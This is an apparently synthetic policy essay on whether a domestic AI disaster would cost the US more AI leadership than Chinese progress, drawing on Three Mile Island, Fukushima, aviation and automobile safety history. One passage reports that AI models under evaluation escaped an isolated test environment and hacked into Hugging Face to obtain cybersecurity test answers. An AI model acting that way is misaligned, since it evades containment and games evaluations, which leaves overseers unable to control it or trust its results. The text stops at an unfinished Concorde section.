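# The argument that a domestic AI disaster threatens US AI leadership more than China does

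## What the argument claims

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and American politicians and technology companies commonly describe them as being in a race. The usual argument against regulating AI in the United States is that rules slow American companies down and cost them money while Chinese developers keep working, so every new rule reduces the American lead. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that opponents of AI regulation constantly invoke competition with China. He gives the example of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump cancelled in May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony. Trump told reporters he cancelled it because the country was ahead of China and he would not risk the lead. The version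 he signed in June sets up voluntary government testing of powerful new models thirty days before release, compared with ninety in the cancelled draft.

In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese dominance as the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer quotes the essay in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behaviour only partly matches what its operators want. Lawfare cited his remarks alongside similar ones by Vice President Vance.

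Advocates of the domestic-disaster argument agree that the United States should stay ahead of China and that heavy restriction of AI would hurt, but they disagree about where that restriction will come from. They expect it to follow either an AI disaster or a public turn against the technology without one. An AI disaster here means a single event in which an AI system, or somebody using one, causes harm grave enough to dominate national politics. Either way, they argue, the country would lose more of its AI leadership than Chinese progress could take from it. Leadership can mean building the best models (a frontier lead) or using AI most widely across the economy and the state (a diffusion lead), and a disaster might damage one and spare the other. For example, a ban on training very large models would hurt the frontier lead, while diffusion would suffer first if hospitals and banks stopped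 buying AI.

### The Chernobyl comparison

Janet Egan and Cole Salvador made the argument most fully in a March 2025 article titled *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, published in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. Egan works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The article appeared shortly after Trump asked his advisers for an AI Action Plan to sustain American dominance, while press reports suggested that his administration would dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute.

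Egan and Salvador begin with nuclear power, which more than half of Americans wanted to expand in the early 1970s. Then a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters followed. They cite a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide associated with Three Mile Island, though this correlation doesn't establish the cause. They argue that an industry needs what they call a social license, the public's willingness to let it operate, and that an accident can destroy this license even for plants that never failed. Germany, for example, closed all 17 of its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

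The article's nuclear analogy fits poorly with its focus on domestic disasters. Chernobyl and Fukushima changed nuclear policy in countries where nothing had gone wrong. Similarly, an AI disaster abroad could turn Americans against AI, and an American disaster could set back other countries' AI industries as well as America's.

The argument then applies this pattern to AI. Egan and Salvador concede that AI had not yet caused significant and widespread harm when they wrote, but they expect danger in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and biotechnology. As AI writes more of the world's software, hidden flaws in that code give hackers more to exploit. In biology, OpenAI had warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Egan and Salvador do not develop the case for infrastructure. Most Americans already felt more concern than excitement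 about AI, and a large incident would deepen that concern into support for burdensome regulation. The resulting slowdown would delay new drugs and economic growth, and it could let China overtake the United States in the economic and military uses of AI. It would also discredit the American approach abroad, leaving the European Union's heavier rules or China's use of AI for social control as the alternatives.

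The proposed remedy is surprisingly small. Proponents want the government to keep its technical experts, test the most advanced models together with the companies, run a central system for reporting AI incidents, and decide in advance who does what in a crisis. Their opposition to heavy rules based on speculative fears sounds much like that of accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and see restriction as the main danger.

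Egan's later work uses the same reasoning but calls for stronger measures. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a CNAS report, describes risk management as a prerequisite for progress and asks the White House to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and data, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. No human directed the intrusion, and the damage was limited. Ruby Scanlon and Egan responded in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) by calling for mandatory incident reporting that would also cover models a company uses only internally.

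### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument has five premises:

1. A grave AI harm inside the United States is likely enough to matter for policy.
2. Such a harm would bring government restriction, or a loss of demand as people and firms reject the technology, or both.
3. That restriction or lost demand would cost the United States more AI leadership than early regulation would, meaning rules adopted before a disaster on the basis of expected risk.
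4. The United States is more exposed to this kind of setback than China is.
5. The resulting loss of leadership would exceed any loss that Chinese progress could inflict.

The conclusion is that preventing disasters serves competitiveness, so a person who cares only about beating China should still want safeguards.

Egan and Salvador argue that a disaster is plausible, that the public would react and that the reaction would be damaging. They do not weigh an American disaster against Chinese progress or discuss how China would fare after a disaster of its own. They describe China as the country that gains when America stalls. They come close to ranking the two threats only in their last line, where they say that breaking things is the surest way to slow progress.

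The conclusion doesn't depend on ranking the two threats. If a disaster is likely enough, and if light rules now would do less damage than harsh rules later, prevention is worthwhile even for someone who thinks China is the bigger worry. The conclusion does assume that the early safeguards work. A reporting system collects records of failures, but it may not help anyone prevent a disaster. Egan and colleagues partly address this by also proposing that agencies rehearse their response to incidents, so that a setback doesn't cause a panic that delays American AI by years. Rehearsal would reduce the damage from a disaster even if nobody could have prevented it.

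The premise about cost looks strong as long as early regulation stays as light as these writers propose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body of technical AI expertise, has a budget of roughly $10 million a year. Scanlon and Egan cite recommendations of $59 million to $100 million. By comparison, leading American companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Regulation also brings compliance costs, which grow as reporting and testing become compulsory. More ambitious early rules therefore have a smaller cost advantage over the rules that legislators adopt quickly under public pressure after a disaster.

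China's experience also poses a problem for the argument. Sheehan points out that for four years China has had the most burdensome AI regulations in the world, including a rule that models must answer at least 90 percent of a set of politically and socially sensitive questions "correctly" before release, and that it largely caught up over that time. He offers this as a reply to the claim that regulation loses the race, and it is a good one. But he also holds that capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than policy. If so, strict rules after a disaster might not reduce US leadership much either. An advocate of the domestic-disaster argument would have to answer that panic produces a different kind of rule, such as a moratorium on data centers, which takes away computing power itself.

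The usual source for the idea that America is the more exposed country is a 2023 essay by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley on the CNAS site. They argue that the Chinese authorities systematically suppress the public's experience of disasters to protect the government from criticism. But they were writing to warn that Beijing's haste could produce an AI catastrophe in China. Together, these points imply that China could be more likely to have the accident but less likely to suffer political damage from it.

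### Accident, misuse and backlash

Three different triggers could set the process off, and they call for different precautions.

An accident is a harm that nobody intended, such as a much larger version of the Hugging Face intrusion. Alignment research and better containment during testing are directly relevant to preventing accidents.

In a case of misuse, the system does what its user asks, and the user means harm. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described five cases of people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons. Controls on who can use a capability might protect against this, but making the system more obedient would not. The political consequences are also harder to predict than those of an accident, because the public can blame someone other than the developer. If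 the attacker were foreign, Congress might well vote for more AI in national defence and leave the developers alone.

Backlash, meaning organised opposition that restricts a technology or cuts demand for it, can arise without a disaster. Nur Laiq, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, argued in the Financial Times that the United States will fall behind China if Americans come to feel that others have imposed AI on them. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 ran the whole article in translation under the title *美国AI为何可能输给中国？* (2026). Laiq cites rising distrust in polls, spreading protests against data centers, and crowds booing technology executives, and wants the White House and Congress to sponsor a year-long national dialogue on AI under an independent commission. A June 2026 opinion piece in The Washington Times agrees that backlash threatens American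 leadership, calling the anti-AI mood among young Americans a gift to China. But it wants the opposite response, because it treats every hour the country spends debating AI as an hour lost to China.

### A worse event or a larger threat

Two claims in this debate are easy to confuse. The first is that a domestic AI disaster, if it happened, would hurt American leadership more than Chinese progress does. The second is that a disaster is the larger threat even when its harm is weighted by its probability. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because a one-in-ten chance of losing five years is an expected loss of six months, which is less than the near-certain loss of one year.

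Nearly everything in the Just Security article supports the conditional claim. Egan and Salvador write that a disaster "could" undermine trust and that a slowdown "could" help China, without giving a probability for either. These possibilities are enough to justify modest precautions. But the premise about Chinese progress can guide a choice between priorities only if the domestic danger is the greater one, and the article does not establish that.

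Other security scholars have reached the opposite conclusion. In a Foreign Affairs article excerpted by the Atlantic Council, Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Laura Resnik Samotin write that the United States could move so slowly that competitors overtake it, or so fast that unsafe systems cause deadly accidents. They judge slowness the larger risk but still say that attention to safety is critical.

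The two threats also interact. A year of stalled American AI development would do little harm to US leadership if China were five years behind, but a great deal if China were six months behind. Chinese progress therefore makes an American disaster more damaging to US leadership, and adding up the two losses separately would count some of the same damage twice.

### Claims that resemble it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tells a story that starts from the same event and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The head of a leading AI company, whom he does not name, told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case. Russell said at a summit, covered in NDTV's report *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, that this was because it would get governments to regulate. According to Gardels's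 Noema essay, *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive did not expect governments to step in without such a shock, and thought that if they stayed out, a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe would come later. Like the domestic-disaster argument, his remark assumes that disaster brings regulation, but he sees that regulation as a benefit, while Egan and Salvador see burdensome regulation as a harm. The story is thin evidence because it is one man's account of a private conversation with an unnamed person.

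Another related claim is that uncontrolled AI is itself a greater security danger than China. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then losing control of it would be catastrophic. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, makes a similar case for general readers and asks the American and Chinese governments to treat safety as a shared priority. He is a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed and sits on the board of a political action committee that supports AI guardrails. In both articles, the harm is the deaths or wrecked infrastructure, which would be just as bad if America kept its lead.

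The essay in The Conversation contradicts the domestic-disaster argument. Chinese companies rely on distillation, training their models on the output of American ones, and the essay borrows Sheehan's comparison of America to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does. If so, a slowdown after an American disaster would also hold China back, and the leapfrog that Egan and Salvador fear would be much less likely. An advocate of safety rules can use either argument, but using both requires explaining how they fit together.

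*The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations by Chris McGuire, who works there on China and emerging technologies, gives the warning closest to this argument. He predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election because of lost jobs, misuse of AI for hacking or biological weapons, and government surveillance of citizens through data that agencies can buy without a warrant. These pressures build up over years and can do so without a single catastrophe. Already, 46 percent of voters view AI negatively and 26 percent view it positively. He argues that the longer Washington puts off serious rules, the more likely Congress is to write them hastily during a crisis, and the more likely those rules are to protect Americans badly and devastate competitiveness.

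This is nearly the same as the domestic-disaster argument's reasoning about early and late regulation. But McGuire thinks unsafe AI, extreme concentration of wealth and the loss of leadership to China would each be catastrophic, and he does not rank the domestic danger above the foreign one. He also wants tighter controls to keep China from getting American chips, cloud computing and models, because a larger lead would give the United States more room to regulate at home without handing China the advantage.

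## Whether Three Mile Island stopped American nuclear power

Nuclear power is the Just Security article's main evidence that a disaster can wreck an industry, and Three Mile Island is the only one of the article's three accidents that happened in the United States. The accident turned many Americans against new reactors, but American utilities had placed their last order for one the year before.

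### The accident and the response

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and operator errors drained cooling water from one of the reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. About half of the core melted, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes*. But the accident did not lead to the outcome experts had long feared, in which molten fuel breaks through the reactor vessel and the containment building.

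The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses reactors. Its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls the accident the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but says that the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects. According to NRC figures reproduced in Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

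The political reaction was much larger than the physical harm. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) recounts that President Carter was still calling for faster licensing of nuclear plants in March 1979, but by April he described nuclear power as a last resort. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while its staff investigated the accident and reviewed the rules. It then tightened its oversight and overhauled emergency planning and operator training. The Heritage Foundation's *Three Mile Island and Chernobyl* lists further changes, including at least two resident inspectors for every plant and a new institute, created by the industry, to evaluate plants and share what they learned.

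### The change in public opinion

Before the accident, most Americans wanted more reactors. In 1976, voters in about half a dozen states soundly rejected activists' proposals to halt nuclear construction, according to the nuclear advocate Jack Devanney. He adds that through 1978, polls favoured building plants by two to one. Support fell from a record 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Those two figures can't show exactly when support fell, but if opinion was still favourable in 1978, the accident is the obvious explanation.

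The change in public opinion after 1979 is harder to explain. Egan and Salvador say that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear energy by 1984, and they attribute this to the accident. But Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls on whether to build new plants, found that opinion was fairly evenly divided after Three Mile Island and that opposition grew strongly only in the early 1980s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, he linked much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and found that Chernobyl had little effect on American opinion. So the accident probably ended majority support for nuclear power, while fear of nuclear war accounts for some of the later opposition.

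### The 72 and 90 percent estimates

The shift in opinion supports the domestic-disaster argument only if it led to fewer reactors. On this point, Egan and Salvador cite the 72 percent fall after Three Mile Island and a finding that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

Both figures probably come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2012), whose *Splitting Atoms* covers 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. He describes his database in a Slate article, *Nuclear Inertia* (2011). It combines International Atomic Energy Agency records of the location and date of every nuclear plant built in those years with data on nearly 75 nuclear accidents and on each country's wealth, energy security and energy production. He then used a logit model, which estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to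 study whether a country builds a plant. The model included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as separate factors, and he found that both sharply reduced the probability of construction.

If the 72 percent comes from this model, it describes a drop in the likelihood that a country builds a reactor, for example from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. Egan and Salvador's wording suggests that the world built 72 percent fewer reactors. These claims differ because a country that goes from ten new reactors to one still counts as building.

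The accident is also hard to separate from other changes around 1979. Fuhrmann's model tests explanations such as economic development, energy security and the supply of nuclear technology, but not interest rates or growth in electricity demand. If changes in either discouraged construction in the same years, their effect could appear in the model as an effect of the accident. The German economic institute DIW Berlin notes that the number of new plants under construction worldwide had been declining since 1975.

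The estimate is also an average over very different countries. Fuhrmann found that accidents deterred construction most in democracies and in countries that had not previously invested in nuclear energy. The United States was a democracy but had by far the most reactors, so the effect there could have been larger or smaller than the average.

*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reached a different answer by measuring the total capacity of reactors under construction in 31 countries each year from 1965 to 2009. This measure captures how much a country was building as well as whether it was building. Three Mile Island had no negative effect on it worldwide. Chernobyl did, though the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. Csereklyei concludes that an accident is likely to do lasting damage in the country where it happens, which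 fits the domestic-disaster argument better than the worldwide result does.

Sweden shows how an accident could change a country's nuclear policy without stopping reactor construction. After Three Mile Island, the Swedish government called a referendum that led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Csereklyei cites research concluding that the referendum would not have happened without the accident. But the same government then let utilities load fuel into new plants and build more.

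The case for a large Chernobyl effect is stronger, since Fuhrmann and Csereklyei agree on it. A later study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) estimates that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants over 38 years, almost entirely because democracies slowed their construction. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier working paper, found that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which it interprets as a sign of the energy industry's political influence. If that is right, the size of a backlash depends partly on whether a powerful group would benefit from it.

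### Orders had already stopped

The history of reactor orders is the best evidence against the 1979 accident as the main cause. American utilities ordered no reactors after 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, traced American reactors from construction permit to completion, cancellation or shutdown. Utilities cancelled more than half of the reactors they ordered, and about 40 percent of those cancellations came before 1979.

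Koomey and Hultman attribute much of this to electricity demand. Demand had grown by about 7 percent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities planned their reactors expecting this to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, it grew by about 3 percent a year. Utilities usually keep 15 to 20 percent more generating capacity than they need to meet peak demand. This reserve reached 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and it stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity had little reason to start a project that would sell no power for many years.

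They also point to interest rates, which peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981 and made long projects very expensive to finance. This part of their case is weaker. The 20 percent rate was nominal and inflation was high, so the real cost of borrowing was lower. Csereklyei also found no significant effect of real interest rates on reactor construction across the 31 countries she studied. She did find an effect of energy consumption, which supports the point about demand.

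The industry had also made mistakes. It rushed to build larger reactors before it had much experience with smaller ones, and companies began building many of them with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. A 1978 law then opened electricity generation to independent companies. In the competitive markets that followed, investors bore the risk of cost overruns, which utilities had previously passed on to their customers.

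Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, and that the accident did lasting damage to the industry's credibility. But they judge that the other factors together did more to prevent new orders.

Poberejsky and Gex dispute this. They note that most cancellations came after the accident, and that the later ones were more drastic. Of the 94 reactors under construction in 1979, utilities completed 52 and cancelled 42. They had abandoned only three reactors in mid-construction before the accident, but abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. A company that gives up a half-built reactor loses far more than one that drops an order, so these cancellations are probably the best evidence that the accident had a large effect. But utilities also had the most idle capacity in those years, and interest rates were near their peak, so the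 timing alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

Poberejsky and Gex use a synthetic control to estimate the accident's effect. They combine other countries into an artificial "United States" whose reactor numbers resemble the real ones before 1979, then attribute the later gap between the two to the accident. By 2020 the artificial country has 284 reactors and the real one has 96. They conclude that the accident prevented about 200 reactors from being built.

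This estimate is almost certainly too high. The comparison excludes countries such as Belgium, Spain and Sweden because they had also cut back construction, so it measures America mainly against countries that kept building. The artificial country is also a loose match for America before the accident, with 49 reactors in 1970 compared with America's 78. More importantly, the method assumes that American utilities would have kept building like French or Japanese ones without the accident. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by 1978, so much of the gap would have opened anyway.

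The same paper has evidence on technical leadership, which matters more to the AI comparison than the number of plants. American government spending on nuclear research peaked at nearly $6 billion in 1979, in 2022 prices, and fell to about $0.5 billion by the late 1990s. Patents worldwide for obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from an average of 250 a year to around 30 in 1980. But patents in the separate categories for reactors and for power plants did not fall comparably, and American universities awarded about as many doctorates in nuclear engineering as before. The accident may well have caused the fall in research money, though a government would also have less reason to fund a technology that nobody was ordering.

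### Whether regulation was the real cause

Many supporters of nuclear power blame regulation for its decline, and accelerationists make the same point about AI. In the nuclear case, this explanation makes the accident look more important if the rules came after it and less important if they came before.

Most of the regulatory change came before the accident. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) measured how long the government took to license American reactors and found that the licensing burden began to rise sharply around 1970. A 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland required the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to write its own environmental impact statement for each reactor. Licensing stopped for 18 months. Construction permit reviews took an average of 14 months before the ruling, 40 months for applications already under review when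 the court ruled, and 33 months for later applications. The average review for an operating licence, which a plant needs before it can run, rose from 21 months to 46 for plants that were partway through the process.

The court ruling was not the only cause, because review times were already rising in the late 1960s. Activists were challenging more licences, and in 1972 the commission opened eighteen months of hearings on emergency cooling systems. It then applied the resulting standards to reactors it had already licensed. Nuclear power therefore faced a backlash several years before Three Mile Island, when no American reactor had suffered a similar accident.

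The rules of the 1970s seem to have made reactors safer. Benson found that a 1 percent longer review for an operating licence was associated with the reactor later reporting 0.4 percent fewer safety incidents a month. He warns that his methods can't prove that the longer reviews caused the reduction.

How much these rules added to construction costs is still disputed. *Three Strikes and Out* (Ebinger, 2011) describes how rules and industry decisions made each other worse. Nearly every utility wanted its own reactor design, so regulators could rarely apply what they had learned from one licence to the next. State and federal agencies often held separate reviews. Utilities could not charge customers for a plant until it began operating, so each delay added to their costs while inflation was high. Opponents learned to cause more delays through the courts. Plants forecast to cost $200 million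 to $300 million ended up costing more than ten times as much.

American regulation and courts can't be the whole explanation, though, because France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays. Koomey and Hultman use this comparison to show that costs could rise without an accident like Three Mile Island. Stricter safety standards in those countries may still have played a part.

The accident still added to the industry's difficulties. After 1979 some state governments refused to cooperate on emergency planning to keep finished plants from getting their operating licences. Poberejsky and Gex go further, describing a de facto moratorium because the NRC issued no construction permits between 1979 and 2012. But the formal pause lasted less than a year, and Benson notes that by the 1980s nobody was proposing new plants. The absence of permits was therefore due at least as much to a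 lack of applicants as to regulators' caution.

### How much the accident explains

Utilities stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so it can't be why they stopped. It can explain part of what happened to the 94 reactors then under construction. More than half of them went into service and 42 were cancelled, but the accident wasn't responsible for all the cancellations, because many of the cancelled plants had lost their economic justification. The accident may also have made a recovery in later decades less likely by eroding public support for the industry, but this effect is very hard to quantify.

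Three Mile Island is weak evidence that an accident can stop a technology with strong demand, because nuclear power in 1979 had too much capacity and too few customers. American AI companies are in nearly the opposite position and are building infrastructure on a huge scale. With that much demand to meet, their investors would have good reasons to continue after an accident and to lobby hard against restrictions.

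But strong economics did not protect nuclear power in Japan. Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors within about a year of the 2011 Fukushima accident. They had supplied around 30 percent of the country's electricity, and their owners had already paid to build them, so closing them was expensive. Electricity prices rose as Japan burned more fossil fuel. By 2015, Japan's spending on nuclear research had fallen to half its 2010 level. Only 12 of the reactors were running again by February 2024, according to Poberejsky and Gex.

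Fukushima is a better precedent for the domestic-disaster argument than Three Mile Island. The accident led Japan's government to shut down nuclear power, which the country used heavily and still needed. It was also much graver, with about 170,000 people evacuated, so it is closer to the kind of AI disaster the argument is about.

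## Why aviation and cars survived their accidents and Concorde did not

Cars and airliners have killed far more Americans than nuclear power has, yet the United States has never tried to give up either. Comparing these industries with others that recovered poorly helps identify what lets a technology recover from accidents. Even when a technology survives, the country that pioneered it can fall behind, as Britain did in jet airliners.

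### Deaths on the roads and in the air

Early cars were very dangerous. In 1921, crashes killed 13,253 Americans, or 24 for every 100 million miles driven, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026). By 2024 the rate had fallen about 95 percent, to 1.19. Annual deaths kept rising for decades because people drove so much more. They peaked at 55,600 in 1972 and were still at 39,254 in 2024.

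These deaths came a few at a time, in crashes that people could blame on a driver, so no single crash could dominate national politics. Americans also had more than 10 million registered vehicles by 1921, and many of the voters who might have restricted cars owned one. Cincinnati still held a vote in 1923 on whether to require a device in every car that would limit it to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers campaigned against the proposal, and it lost.

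Congress did not provide for federal safety standards for new cars until 1966. The death rate per mile had already fallen by more than three-quarters since 1921, and it has fallen by a similar proportion since 1966, so regulation can't explain the whole decline. Better roads and better emergency medicine probably helped in both periods.

Airlines improved even more. *Table 2-9* from the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics records 17 fatal accidents on American carriers over 1.1 billion miles in 1960, and one over 7.5 billion miles in 2010. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra described in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

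Aviation lacked the protection that cars had, because a single crash could kill more than a hundred people and most of the public did not fly. Jalopnik's *The 70-Year-Old Plane Disaster That Led To The Creation Of The FAA* reports that fewer than a third of Americans flew in 1956, the year of the accident that did most to shape American aviation law.

### The Grand Canyon collision

On June 30, 1956, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 took off from Los Angeles three minutes apart, on routes that crossed near the Grand Canyon. *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an accident history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how they came to be at the same altitude. The TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and a controller refused because the United aircraft was there. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the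 clouds, and the controller agreed. That clearance took them to 21,000 feet anyway, but under visual flight rules, which made pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding each other.

A controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both aircraft were at 21,000 feet and would cross the same line at 10:31. The rules did not require him to warn either crew, and he did not. The aircraft collided at about that time, killing all 128 people on the two planes.

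The danger of midair collisions was well known. American aircraft had collided 80 times between 1950 and 1955, although no collision had involved two large airliners. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, while radar covered only the areas around large airports. The government had cut the budget of the agency that ran air traffic control. After a 1955 study called the need for better traffic management critical, President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to draw up a plan.

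Curtis was already at work when the aircraft collided, and the accident brought the public pressure and money that reform had lacked. Within two months, military and civilian officials settled a long dispute over which navigation system to use. Airlines had been waiting for that decision before buying equipment. In 1957, Congress passed a law to modernise air traffic control, and Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency.

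Even so, Congress created the agency only after two more collisions in the spring of 1958, both between military and civilian aircraft. Eisenhower asked for swift action in a message of June 13, reproduced in the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23. *Air Law*, a note on the act in the Michigan Law Review, says the crashes made Congress see the need for immediate action, although several groups had already studied the problem.

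This case is a problem for the domestic-disaster argument, because the regulation that followed helped the industry grow. The collisions exposed a shortage of the radar, controllers and common navigation equipment that airlines needed to fly more. An equivalent for AI is harder to find. Shared security standards might help the industry grow, but a ban on large training runs would not.

### How crashes led to improvements

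The new agency did not make flying safer at once. Elwood Quesada, its first administrator, required weather radar and flight recorders in passenger aircraft, made airline pilots retire at 60 and punished violations harshly. Pilots went on strike, airline owners called the rules unreasonable, and accident rates rose in the early 1960s, according to a 2026 Drew University undergraduate thesis by Woolard on the history of aviation safety. In December 1960, two airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people, more than had died in the Grand Canyon collision. Quesada's successor, Najeeb Halaby, tried cooperation instead. He restored immunity for pilots who reported near misses, but critics then accused the agency of lax oversight.

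Woolard argues that aviation had lacked an independent investigator. The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated crashes in those years and often clashed with the FAA over what to do about them. The law that created the Department of Transportation in 1966 gave the job to a new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which became fully independent in 1975. The NTSB can't make rules, but the FAA must respond formally to each of its recommendations.

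The NTSB investigated the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots took a controller's phrase as permission to descend immediately, but the controller meant that they could descend after passing a certain point. The board put most of the blame on the crew but also criticised the FAA, which had known for years that pilots and controllers understood such phrases differently. Within a year of the crash, the FAA required every airliner to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. It also clarified its terminology and set up a system for reporting incidents.

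Independent investigation can't explain the whole improvement, though. Deaths per 100 million aircraft-miles fell from 44 in 1960 to 17 in 1965 and 5 in 1970, before the NTSB became independent. Single-year rates are unreliable because one large crash can dominate them, and the rate was back up to 14 in 1985. Jet engines were also much more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, so airlines would probably have become safer under the old board too.

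Certification lets a regulator apply the lesson of one crash to every similar aircraft. The FAA must approve a new design before airlines can use it, and can order every American operator of a model to correct a fault found later. The system depends on how closely the regulator examines each design. The FAA left much of the assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Air travel recovered, but Boeing's European rival Airbus overtook it as the largest maker of airliners.

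Carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can order recalls. Lawsuits give them a further reason to find faults. In 1916, New York's highest court allowed a driver to sue Buick over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Courts later held carmakers liable for crash injuries that a safer design would have prevented. Insurers also have money at stake, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results so buyers can compare models. The death rate per mile fell by 64 percent between 1975 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), though it is hard to say how much of this is due to insurers or courts.

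Liability can also shrink an industry. American companies shipped nearly 18,000 small private and business aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, some over decades-old aircraft, and Congress responded in 1994 by barring most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Lawsuits were only part of the cause, because high interest rates and a glut of used aircraft had also hurt sales.

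### Why some risks frighten people more

Neither the number of deaths nor the quality of the investigation predicts how strongly the public will react to an accident. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out an influential explanation of these reactions in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new each one was and how far a person could control it. They found that most of these ratings reduced to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scored high on dread if it seemed uncontrollable and able to kill many people at once, and high on unfamiliarity if it seemed new, invisible or poorly understood by science.

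The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk tracked the expected number of deaths a year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first.

Unfamiliarity had a weaker link to the demand for regulation, but it affects how people interpret an accident. Slovic observed that a train wreck can kill many people with little political disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn et al., 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, proposed a framework for how psychological, social and cultural processes turn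 events that experts consider minor into large social and economic losses.

These findings don't predict which technologies governments will restrict. Slovic measured what people said they wanted, and legislators also hear from companies and customers. Flying survived even though it has several features people dread, such as passengers' lack of control and the chance that a crash will kill everyone aboard. Its usefulness may have helped. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a study of attitudes to AI, notes that across many technologies people tend to see the useful ones as safer. People may also find more uses for things they already consider safe, so the pattern doesn't show which judgement comes first.

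AI probably counts as unfamiliar on Slovic's scale, because even its developers can't fully explain how a model reaches its answers. An AI accident could therefore cause a political reaction out of proportion to its death toll, as Three Mile Island did. Everyday use should make AI more familiar. But people used to chatbots may still dread an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, if it has access to a power grid.

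### Concorde had failed before it crashed

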